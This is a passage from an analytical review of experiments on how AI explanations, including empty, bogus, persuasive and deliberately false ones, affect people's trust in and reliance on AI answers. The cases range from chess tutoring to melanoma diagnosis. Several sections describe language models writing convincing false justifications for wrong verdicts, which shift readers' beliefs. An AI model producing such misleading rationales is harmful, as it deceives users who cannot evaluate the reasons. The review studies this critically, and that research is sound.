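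The same team had already tried the design on chess. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught online workers two tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (attacking a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one). When someone made a wrong move in practice, the agent recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. Another also read an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A puzzle's score was

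1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds),

so people scored higher if they made fewer mistakes and worked faster.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practice, with recommendations** | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| **Test, without help** | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebic group scored highest, significantly above the group without explanations. Once the agent stopped helping, the placebic group's average fell by 21% and became the lowest of the three, while the informative group kept its score. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that empty reasons gave people confidence in the agent. That would fit the practice scores, because anyone who took the recommended move without hesitating finished sooner. But the researchers did not measure how readily people accepted the moves, so this remains a guess.

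The experiment is also weaker than the Social Security one in other ways. Whenever an explanation appeared, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment, which slowed only the groups with explanations. The researchers also discarded 163 of 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They discarded 43 or 44% in every group, so the exclusions probably did not create the difference, but only 70 people remained. Satisfaction again did not differ reliably between the groups.

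Both experiments are evidence against the strongest version of the placebo claim, that people who know little about a subject cannot use an explanation's content. Hardly anyone in the Social Security experiment claimed expertise, and informative messages still helped. But those messages were unusually easy to use, because each gave a simple rule that was always correct, and the right answer was on the screen beside it. The person with the mole does not have the right answer to compare the AI's reasons with.

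### When people notice that a reason is empty

Unlike a patient given a sugar pill, a reader can notice that an explanation is empty. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert found that most of their readers did. They studied 37 high-school students, aged 13 to 18, on Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises. Some students got a real explanation, with the number of attempts they would probably need and the number their peers had needed. Others read that Wiski recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The rest got no explanation.

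On questions about trust, the placebic group did not differ reliably from the group without explanations, though its median ratings of the site's competence and integrity were the lowest of the three groups. Real explanations raised a combined trust score above that of both other groups, an effect of the explanations' content, but answers to a single direct question about trust showed no reliable difference. Some students complained that the placebic explanation explained nothing. Another gave it as a reason for trust, writing "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm".

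Students who got a placebic explanation accepted recommended exercises more often than those who got none (p = .039 in a one-sided test), as did those who got a real one. This looks like a presence effect on reliance without a rise in stated trust. The evidence is fragile because the published test statistics imply that the comparison between the placebic and no-explanation groups included only about 20 students. Students also gave up very little by accepting a recommendation. Ooge and colleagues suggest that students who got no explanation may have preferred the full list of exercises because it showed difficulty labels, which served as a kind of explanation.

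A visibly bad explanation can do worse than no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 university students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with labels from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students also saw coloured boxes, a simplified heatmap, over the parts of the picture that had supposedly decided the label. The boxes marked sensible features such as eyes, ears and paws for one group, and the background or a nondescript patch of fur for another.

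The students then predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new pictures right and estimated its overall accuracy. On both measures, students who had seen the senseless boxes rated the classifier as less accurate than students who had seen no boxes did. Sensible boxes did not raise the estimates above the no-box level, so showing an explanation did not by itself make the classifier seem more accurate.

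That is a poor test of the cue account for low-capacity users, because everyone knows what distinguishes a cat from a dog, whereas a lay person would often have no idea whether a box on a skin photograph was in a sensible place. Nourani and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well each set of boxes explained the label, which made the content hard to ignore. And a box on a patch of grass seems like a wrong reason rather than an empty one. In the formula from the previous section, *q* is negative and *e* is high, so the explanation should lower reliance.

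The students' reaction was not necessarily sound, either. A classifier might really use the grass to recognize dogs, and the box would then correctly show how it works. People who judge a system by whether its reasons resemble their own may underrate one that is accurate for unfamiliar reasons.

### Reasons from people and reasons from machines

People may have learned from experience to respect other people's reasons without extending this to reasons from machines.

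*In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) tested something close to this with 491 people. They used a website that claimed to detect fake news or assess personality with AI, and that presented its rules as either written by humans or learned from data. According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, empty reasons lowered uncertainty and raised trust when they seemed to come from a human, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. That summary is slightly misleading, because every participant dealt with an AI, and the "human" was an AI described as following human-made rules.

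Lee and colleagues (2022) compared a human moderator with an AI in an online experiment. The 384 participants saw a news site from which one or the other had removed comments. According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, an empty reason for the removal made the human moderator seem less biased, but not the AI. A real reason, however, made people less suspicious of the AI's political motives.

Both experiments measured people's opinions of a system, not whether they followed its answers. They also predate ChatGPT, and people who have since spent years talking with fluent software may now respond to its reasons more as they would to a person's. The results from machines are also mixed. Pias and colleagues, whose work is also summarized in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that empty reasons strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

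### Plausible reasons with random content

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*, 2023) tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. They asked 80 people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest between 1980 and 1998 had finished first or last. After answering, participants saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. There was no AI, and the researchers set the predictions to be right half the time and to contradict about half of each person's answers.

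Half of the participants also got explanations for the predictions. The researchers picked a random line from each song's lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain the prediction. Some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery or the upbeat tempo, although the AI supposedly had access to only the title, singer, country and lyrics. None of the participants remarked on this discrepancy.

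People given bogus reasons reported more trust in the AI than people given none, but seemed less willing to follow it. Their median trust score was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 without reasons. Seven of the 40 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who got no reasons. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, and the numbers are too small to conclude that the explanations caused a gap between what people said and what they did. Only 31 people answered the trust questions. The difference between seven and ten switchers is 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, and the average rate of switching was 8% in both groups.

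The experiment measures overreliance, which few studies in this line of research do. When people's own answer was right and the AI contradicted it, they switched to the wrong answer 9% of the time without reasons and 7% with them, so there is no sign that the uninformative reasons misled people. However, people had already committed to an answer, which may have made them less likely to switch in either group. The experiment also had no group with informative explanations, so it could not estimate the effect of an explanation's content.

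Lukassen and colleagues had both comparison groups but used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human non-experts. The models saw forecasts of a household's electricity use for 60 weeks, along with the inputs, the SHAP numbers and general accuracy figures. They chose which of four ranges each forecast's error fell in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Sometimes they also saw a written explanation of the forecast, and sometimes they saw one written for a different week.

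| | No explanation | Another week's explanation | The right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgments** | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| **Average confidence** | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |

Shuffling explanations is a good way to make a placebo because it keeps length, tone and format constant. The placebic texts are the informative ones, matched to different weeks. But an explanation from another week gives wrong information instead of none, and a careful reader could notice that its figures did not match those on the screen.

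Lukassen and colleagues conclude from these results that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content, but the statistics are less clear. The right explanation reliably raised confidence, while the effect of the wrong week's explanation narrowly missed significance (p = .051). The two explanations did not differ reliably (p = .12), so content may also matter. In another experiment in the same paper, adding the right explanation to the same numbers did not reliably raise confidence (p = .62).

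Even a clear result would be weak evidence about people. The cue account is about readers who lack time, energy or knowledge, whereas a language model reads every word it gets and does not tire. The confidence rating is a number that the model writes, and nobody knows whether text affects it for the same reasons that text affects a person's confidence. The hundreds of judgments came from only two models, which had also written the explanations. The statistical tests show how these two models would probably behave with more weeks of data, but not how other readers would. Lukassen and colleagues call the findings "behavioural analogues" of human ones. They think people might be even more easily swayed, but their experiments cannot test this.

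Their most worrying result came from a task in which they falsified the consumption figures behind some forecasts and asked the models which forecasts were unreliable. The models caught 30% of the falsified cases without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations interpreted the false data as if it were genuine, so their content may have caused the drop. But the task had no placebic group, so any fluent text might have had the same effect.

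### The missing comparison between novices and experts

Almost none of these experiments could have shown whether empty reasons work better on people with less capacity, because the researchers usually tried to keep capacity the same for everyone. Eiband and colleagues recruited only people with an IT background. The Social Security researchers picked their topic partly because nearly everyone is equally unfamiliar with it. Nourani and colleagues spread students who knew about machine learning evenly across the groups. These precautions make sense for comparing explanations, but they remove the variation needed to test the cue account.

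The chess players did differ in whether they rated themselves beginners, intermediates or experts, but these ratings had no detectable relation to how well they played. Splitting the results by self-rated skill would therefore have revealed little about capacity.

A proper comparison of novices and experts would need about four times as many people. The Social Security experiment would need about 756 instead of 189, half of them novices and half experts such as pension advisers. Researchers could avoid recruiting experts by teaching a random half of the novices how filing ages work before the experiment. Random assignment would also keep the many other differences between advisers and novices from biasing the comparison.

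## Which features of real explanations raise reliance

Few explanations outside a laboratory are as empty as "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". A chatbot answering a factual question, for example, usually adds a paragraph of facts that seem to support its answer. Few experiments on such explanations include a placebic group, but researchers have varied single features, such as the text's tone or whether it links to sources, to see what people respond to.

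It is harder to tell why a real explanation persuades someone than why an empty one does. The explanation of a wrong answer usually contains false claims or bad logic. A person who relies more on the answer after seeing it may have reacted to the mere presence of a reason, as the cue account holds, or may have read the reason and believed it. To tell which, researchers have to vary the explanation's content. If only the presence of a reason matters, adding a contradiction or a bad inference should not change how much people rely on the answer.

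### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people made decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. The explanations were lists of factors and heatmaps, similar cases, or counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would change the AI's answer. Haag measured gains in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.1 means average accuracy rose by a tenth of the usual spread between people.

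AI advice with explanations beat no advice by 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). It beat AI advice without explanations by only 0.09.

| Explained advice compared with advice alone | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **All experiments** (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| **Low risk of bias** | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| **High risk of bias** | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| **All except high risk** | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

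Studies typically got a worse rating because researchers did not report how they had assigned people to groups, or had dropped many participants from the analysis. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, but without them the gain could be zero. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference.

A gain this small could mean that explanations hardly affected people, or that they made people rely on the AI much more, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is often wrong, people can agree with it much more without becoming much more accurate. Haag also left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after each decision, as in the Social Security experiment, so the average isn't evidence about what people can learn from explanations.

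### Adding an explanation to a bare answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance directly. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time, although participants did not know this. For each question, ChatGPT had written one explanation supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Participants saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

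| People who gave the AI's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| **AI wrong** | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

People followed the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. Adding an explanation raised agreement by about nine points when the AI was right and seven when it was wrong, averaged over answers with and without sources. The cue account predicts a similar rise in both cases, while the informing account predicts that reliance on wrong answers will fall.

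Other results support this. When there were no sources, people rated the justification for explained answers 5.52 out of 7 if the AI was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. So a good-looking reason was no evidence that the answer was right, as in the bottom row of the earlier table on Bayes' rule. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Around 70% wanted to ask one after an answer with no explanation, compared with 28% after an explained answer. In a direct report of a presence effect, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it came without an explanation.

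However, no group in the experiment saw placebic explanations. ChatGPT's explanations of wrong answers were arguments for those answers, and some people may have found them convincing. The evidence of overreliance is also weaker than the average suggests. When there were no sources, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by less than five points, which could be due to chance.

### Sources and contradictions

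Adding source links to a bare answer, by contrast, raised agreement by six points when the AI was right and lowered it by ten when the AI was wrong. The difference between these two effects was statistically reliable (p = .002). This fits the view that explanations inform people rather than only persuade them.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and participants clicked a link in only 26% of the cases where they could have. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw links but did not click and about 20% for people who saw no links. So the benefit seems to come largely from those who checked, although people who choose to check may be more careful anyway.

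People can also treat the presence of sources as a sign that an answer is right. Sources made people more confident in wrong answers too (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9 for a bare answer), and 29 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. Kim and colleagues used only real links, most of them to accurate pages. They had no comparison group with irrelevant or broken links, so we can't tell how many people would be reassured by a list of links regardless of where it led.

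Adding explanations seems to have undone part of the benefit of sources. When the AI was wrong, 68% of people followed its answer when it had only sources, and 77% did when it also had an explanation. People may feel less need to open a link after reading an explanation that seems to settle the question. They clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

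Three of ChatGPT's twelve explanations for wrong answers in the experiment happened to contradict themselves. In one, ChatGPT claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of the continent as about 430 million, which makes roughly half. People followed 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations but only 70% of those with contradictory ones.

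This is a content effect, and it counts against the strict cue account, under which a contradiction should not matter. But 70% of people still followed an answer that its own explanation refuted, close to the 73% who followed wrong answers with no explanation. The contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the boost that an explanation usually gave. Noticing it took some attention and simple arithmetic, but no special knowledge. A lay person reading that a mole has a ragged border would see no such contradiction. The comparison also depends on only three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

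### Persuasive wording

If people respond to how an explanation sounds, a more forceful one should persuade more people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half read short profiles of secondary-school students and judged whether each student would pass a course. The other half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time.

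One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw a neutral explanation. The other two groups saw explanations that the researchers had asked the model to write in either "a persuasive style" or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One propaganda-style explanation described a manager who worked 28 hours a week as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". All three kinds of explanation were similar in length.

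Contrary to the researchers' prediction, reliance did not rise with persuasiveness. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = .03). The persuasive style came close to having the same effect. The propaganda style did not reliably raise reliance and mainly made people slower to decide. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would explain why accuracy barely moved.

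The neutral explanations in this experiment were close to placebic. They mostly repeated facts from the profile that participants could already see, with a comment on each. One listed three reasons a student would probably pass: the student had never failed a class, studied five to ten hours a week and had missed school only twice. Participants could have worked out most of this themselves, so it is harder to attribute the rise in reliance to new information. The result looks like a presence effect and fits the cue account better than the informing account.

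But the explanation groups also had to wait longer before answering. The explanation appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete, while people who saw only the prediction could answer at once. Some of the effect of showing an explanation may have come from this delay, during which the AI's prediction stayed on the screen.

The propaganda style failed, which is evidence against a simple version of the cue account in which a more forceful tone always persuades more. Readers can take such language as a sign that something is wrong. It probably also mattered that participants learned the right answer after every case and so could judge the AI by its record. Someone asking a chatbot about a mole usually gets no such feedback. Text from newer models is unlikely to change the results much, because the researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4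 and found a similar pattern in measures of tone and persuasiveness.

### False reasons and invalid logic

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines how giving reasons changes the effect of an AI's wrong verdicts. The researchers asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each headline true or false, wrongly about half the time, and people could revise their rating. About half of the participants also got a reason for each verdict. GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for every headline, and the researchers kept the better ones.

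The table shows how believable people found the headlines after the AI's verdict, as calculated from the published statistical model.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| **False headline, rightly called false** | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| **False headline, wrongly called true** | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| **True headline, rightly called true** | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| **True headline, wrongly called false** | 2.61 | 2.36 |

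The verdict itself had the largest influence. Adding a reason to a wrong verdict moved beliefs another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. After wrong verdicts without reasons, people still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones, but when the verdicts included reasons, they found the false headlines more believable.

Danry and colleagues found that people revised their ratings more after reading false explanations than honest ones, and concluded that false explanations are more persuasive. That conclusion is less certain than the results in the table. Someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little when the AI calls it false, but can raise it a lot when the AI calls it true. Wrong verdicts therefore leave more room for ratings to change, even if the reasons given for them are no better.

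The same experiment also tested trivia, which brought the total to 1,192 participants. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, discusses these results in more detail. People rated statements such as "The black box in a plane is black". Wrong verdicts alone made people rate false statements as more believable than true ones, and adding an explanation had no reliable further effect. The researchers suggest that people have little personal investment in trivia and need no reason to change their minds. An explanation evidently does not always raise reliance, since it can add little when people already follow the answer without one.

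The most informative comparison is between false reasons that were logically valid and false reasons that were not. The researchers called a reason valid if the AI's verdict would follow from it, assuming the reason was true. One false headline said that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. The AI's reason was that Musk had offered to buy Facebook, which the researchers counted as valid. Another false headline said that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce, and the AI supported it with an invalid reason, a quotation about why nobody should vote for Hillary Clinton.

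Invalid reasons were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (p = .02). For true headlines that the AI wrongly called false, validity made no reliable difference (p = .13). So the content of an explanation mattered at least some of the time, as it did with the contradictory explanations about Brazil.

But this evidence has two weaknesses. Each headline had only one false reason, so the headlines with invalid reasons may have been less believable. The paper's text describes an analysis of people who saw reasons, but the accompanying table counts all 11,780 ratings, including those from people who saw none. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

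A later analysis suggests that readers responded to how well a reason seemed to support the verdict. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public would be to believe the claims in each false reason, and how likely people would be to think those claims supported the verdict. Reasons with more apparent support moved beliefs further in the wrong direction, while the apparent truth of the claims had no reliable relation to belief. The scores are GPT-4's guesses about people, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, but the pattern makes sense. Readers can often tell whether a reason would support a verdict without knowing anything about the subject, but they may lack the knowledge to tell whether the reason is true.

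If that is right, neither account fits these results well. The informing account predicts that people would become better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they did not. They also did not accept every text that had the form of a reason. They seem to have used the part of the content they could evaluate and taken the rest on trust. A false but coherent explanation would then persuade a low-capacity user more than an empty one, because of its content.

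### Length

Longer explanations usually contain more facts, so it is hard to test the effect of length alone. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This fits the cue account and resembles the older finding that padded arguments persuaded the least knowledgeable students most. However, people may feel more confident in an answer without relying on it more, and a longer explanation might include details that they reasonably take as evidence.

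People also describe using length in this way. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One participant, who knew little about language models, said that the more explanation ChatGPT could give, the more they could rely on it. While preparing the main experiment, the researchers found that ChatGPT's responses to simple factual questions were up to 213 words long, and they capped the length at 180 words to make the explanations more alike.

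But length can have the opposite effect. In the headline experiment, when the AI wrongly called a true headline false, people were more likely to keep believing the headline if the AI's reason was longer. For false headlines, length had no reliable relation to belief. Danry and colleagues suggest that a long false explanation may make people realize that the headline is true. It would give them more chances to notice a mistake. This is weak evidence that longer explanations can reduce reliance, because the reasons were only a few sentences long and the researchers compared them across a small set of headlines. Still, it suggests that people stop using length as a simple cue once they start to read critically.

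Length is unlikely to explain the other results in this section. The three styles in the experiment on persuasive wording had similar word counts, and so did the honest and false reasons for the headlines.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is often much longer than an ordinary explanation and seems to show more work. If length and apparent effort were powerful cues, traces should make people accept right and wrong answers alike. Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems included full traces, summaries of traces, and two kinds of written explanation, one arguing for the AI's answer and the other giving arguments for and against it.

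| Answers that people accepted | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 61% | 53% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 65% | 52% |
| **Full trace** | 76% | 55% |
| **Argument for the answer** | 75% | 58% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% |

Full traces raised acceptance mainly for right answers, so people seem to have responded more to the content of the traces than to their presence. However, the groups were small, and none of them saw a placebic trace (one that looks like an explanation but gives no useful information).

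People shown full traces and people shown two-sided arguments were equally accurate (60.4%), and both groups accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Two-sided arguments did make people more sceptical of all answers, so which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 80% of the time, those with full traces would judge about 70% of answers correctly, and those with two-sided arguments about 65%. Two-sided arguments would be preferable where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

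It is hard to explain why the summaries, which are easier to read than the full traces, did less to help people recognize right answers. If the length of the full traces impressed people, the full traces should also have made people more willing to accept wrong answers than the summaries did, but the difference was only about three points. Perhaps the summaries left out the steps that a high-school graduate could follow, but groups of 25 are too small to settle this.

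Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 56.5% of full traces helpful, compared with 83% of the one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had played no part in producing the answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones (calculated from the published rates). When they did not, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

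People judged answers much more selectively when the trace did not satisfy them. A satisfying trace may have led people to think they didn't need to look further, while a confusing or visibly flawed one made them suspicious, often with good reason. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

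## Whether knowledge of the subject protects people

If people follow an AI's reasons because they cannot evaluate them, people who know the subject should be harder to mislead. The experiments with empty reasons could hardly test this, because most of them did not vary how much participants knew. Medical studies have tested it more directly by giving real explanations to lay people, students, family doctors and specialists. Reasons for wrong answers misled the lay people and the students. The results for qualified doctors are mixed, and the best-known evidence that they resist bad reasons comes from a task on which their accuracy was already low.

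### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments on skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. They first read a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and answered two practice questions. The classifier labeled ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

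One group saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence in it. The other groups saw the verdict with a heatmap, three similar cases, or written reasons from GPT-4V. About half of each group judged each photograph alone, then saw the AI's output and gave a final answer. The rest saw the AI's output from the start. The table shows how the AI changed the accuracy of those who judged alone first, about 80 people per format.

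| Change in lay people's accuracy (points) | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| **With heatmap** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| **With similar cases** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| **With written reasons** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Across all formats, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The AI mainly helped people avoid false alarms, since accuracy rose by 11 points for harmless moles but only half a point for melanomas.

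### The break-even point

Compared with the bare verdict, written reasons added 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, adding written reasons therefore changes average accuracy by

4.8 · *p* − 6.5 · (1 − *p*).

Written reasons have no net effect on average accuracy when *p*, the share of the time the AI is right, is 6.5 / 11.3, or about 57.5%. The classifier was right 83% of the time, so written reasons raised average accuracy by about 2.9 points. With an AI that was right half the time, the same reactions would have lowered average accuracy by about 0.9 points.

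People could make this gain without understanding anything. Someone who copied every AI verdict without looking at the photographs would have scored 83%, compared with the 75.8% that people averaged with the AI's help. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, attributes the improvement to people relying more on the models. She told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting".

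The same two numbers can show whether people became more selective. With only two possible answers, the share of verdicts that people followed rose by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Reasons that raise both shares equally leave people's accuracy unchanged if the AI is right 50% of the time. Reasons that help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones either lower that threshold or improve accuracy however often the AI errs.

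By this test, written reasons persuaded people but did not inform them. The rise in agreement is statistically reliable (p = .03), but the 1.7-point narrowing of the gap between the two shares could easily be chance. Neither the gain when the AI was right (p = .18) nor the loss when it was wrong (p = .11) is statistically reliable by itself, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 57.5%.

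People can switch to the AI's answer only where they disagree with it, so their starting accuracy matters. If they began with 70% accuracy on every photograph, they disagreed with about 30% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. Written reasons would then have persuaded 45% of the people who disagreed with a right verdict and 30% of those who disagreed with a wrong one. That would be some sign that people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But many people probably also misjudge the photographs that a classifier gets wrong. If people began with only 50% accuracy on those, the shares would be 45% and 42%, which would be almost no sign that they could tell the difference.

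### Good and bad written reasons

Three dermatologists rated how accurately each explanation described the photograph and how well it supported a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues classed an explanation as good if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on both ratings. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained 9 points more from written reasons than from being shown similar cases, and 11 points more than from heatmaps. When the explanations were good, the formats did not differ reliably.

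People do not seem to have responded to the quality of the written reasons as a dermatologist would. When the AI was right, they gained about ten points more from poor reasons than from good ones, and when it was wrong, quality made a difference of only one point (calculated from the published statistical model). Zewe likewise reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The ten-point difference may be an accident, because the good and poor reasons accompanied different photographs. But the cue account predicts a content effect near zero for lay people.

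DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article in the health-technology press, makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. GPT-4V wrote each explanation once, and the researchers did not select or edit them, but the article describes some as intentionally low quality, which would have made this a controlled test. The article also attributes the extra reliance to the "mere presence" of the text, which the experiment cannot show because it had no placebic group.

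Xu and colleagues suggest that the content of the explanations could have mattered because someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border may look again at an ambiguous border and see it as irregular. An empty reason would not have that effect. The lesson at the start may have strengthened the effect, because the researchers had told GPT-4V to refer to the same warning signs that people had just learned.

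GPT-4V's instructions also left it little room to express doubt. They stated the diagnosis as fact, called for the shortest possible explanation and told it to list only criteria it was certain of. Xu and colleagues accept that this may have made the tone more confident. The experiments took place in 2024, and GPT-4V is now an old model. A newer one might describe moles more accurately, object to a wrong diagnosis if its instructions allowed, or defend it more skilfully, so the effects may differ in size with current systems.

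### Physicians on a harder task

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with six years of experience on average, looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. With its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 33% of cases, up from 11.5%. When the AI was wrong, no format changed their accuracy by more than about two percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall".

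Accuracy is a poor measure of whether people resist wrong AI advice on this task. When a lay person gives up a right answer about a mole for the AI's wrong one, their accuracy falls. But most physicians were already wrong before they saw the AI's answer. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis relied on it too much, yet their accuracy stayed the same.

The physicians' accuracy also started too low to fall far. When written reasons supported a wrong verdict, lay people's accuracy fell 21 points from roughly 70%, a loss of about three in ten of their right answers. If the physicians had been just as easy to mislead, their accuracy would have fallen about 3.5 points, which is too small a drop to detect reliably in a study of this size.

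Physicians may also have been reluctant to follow the AI in general. They were right in 33% of cases, but would have been right in 79% if they had always copied its diagnosis. They did often add its suggestion to their list, since the share of lists containing the right diagnosis rose from 16% to 60%. But a physician who always keeps their own first diagnosis will avoid adopting the AI's errors even without noticing them.

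It is unclear whether the physicians have high capacity for this task. Someone who names the right disease one time in nine may know too little to evaluate an explanation of it. But recognising a good diagnosis is easier than producing one, and a physician who has forgotten about pityriasis rosea may know at once whether the description fits.

Comparing the AI's verdict plus written reasons to its verdict alone is more relevant to the placebo claim than comparing the AI's help to no help. The table shows the effect of adding reasons, adjusted for differences between participants, with 95% intervals in brackets.

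| Effect of written reasons on accuracy (points) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Lay people** | +5 (−2 to 13) | −6 (−14 to 1) |
| **Physicians** | −10 (−22 to 2) | +3 (−9 to 15) |

Lay people seem to have followed the AI more when it gave reasons, while physicians seem to have followed it less. None of the four estimates is reliable by itself, but the difference between the two groups is about 2.5 standard errors (calculated from the published tables), which would be unusual by chance. Physicians who found GPT-4V's reasons unconvincing may have trusted its diagnoses less, which would fit the earlier prediction that weak reasons can put off people who can evaluate them. But the groups also differed in the photographs they saw, the instructions GPT-4V was given, and how much they could improve or get worse, so knowledge is only one possible cause.

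Written reasons also seemed to help physicians judge how likely they were to be right. Among physicians who received them, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of .49, compared with .08 for physicians without AI help. When the AI was wrong, the correlation held up with written reasons but weakened with the other formats. For lay people, written reasons for wrong verdicts made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

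DHInsights interprets the physicians' result as a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious. However, the published statistics imply that the .49 correlation comes from only about 26 physicians, with one average for confidence and one for accuracy from each. If so, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but an individual physician might still have been unable to tell which of their own diagnoses were wrong.

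### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = .037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease (p = .005).

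This is better evidence that knowledge matters than the comparison with lay people, but the measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. A participant who ignores the AI still counts as deferential if they miss every case that the AI got wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, the chance of missing two such cases is 78%. If students were right only 8% of the time without help, their chance would be 85%. The gap in this invented example is more than six points, close to the one that Xu and colleagues found, even though nobody in it follows the AI.

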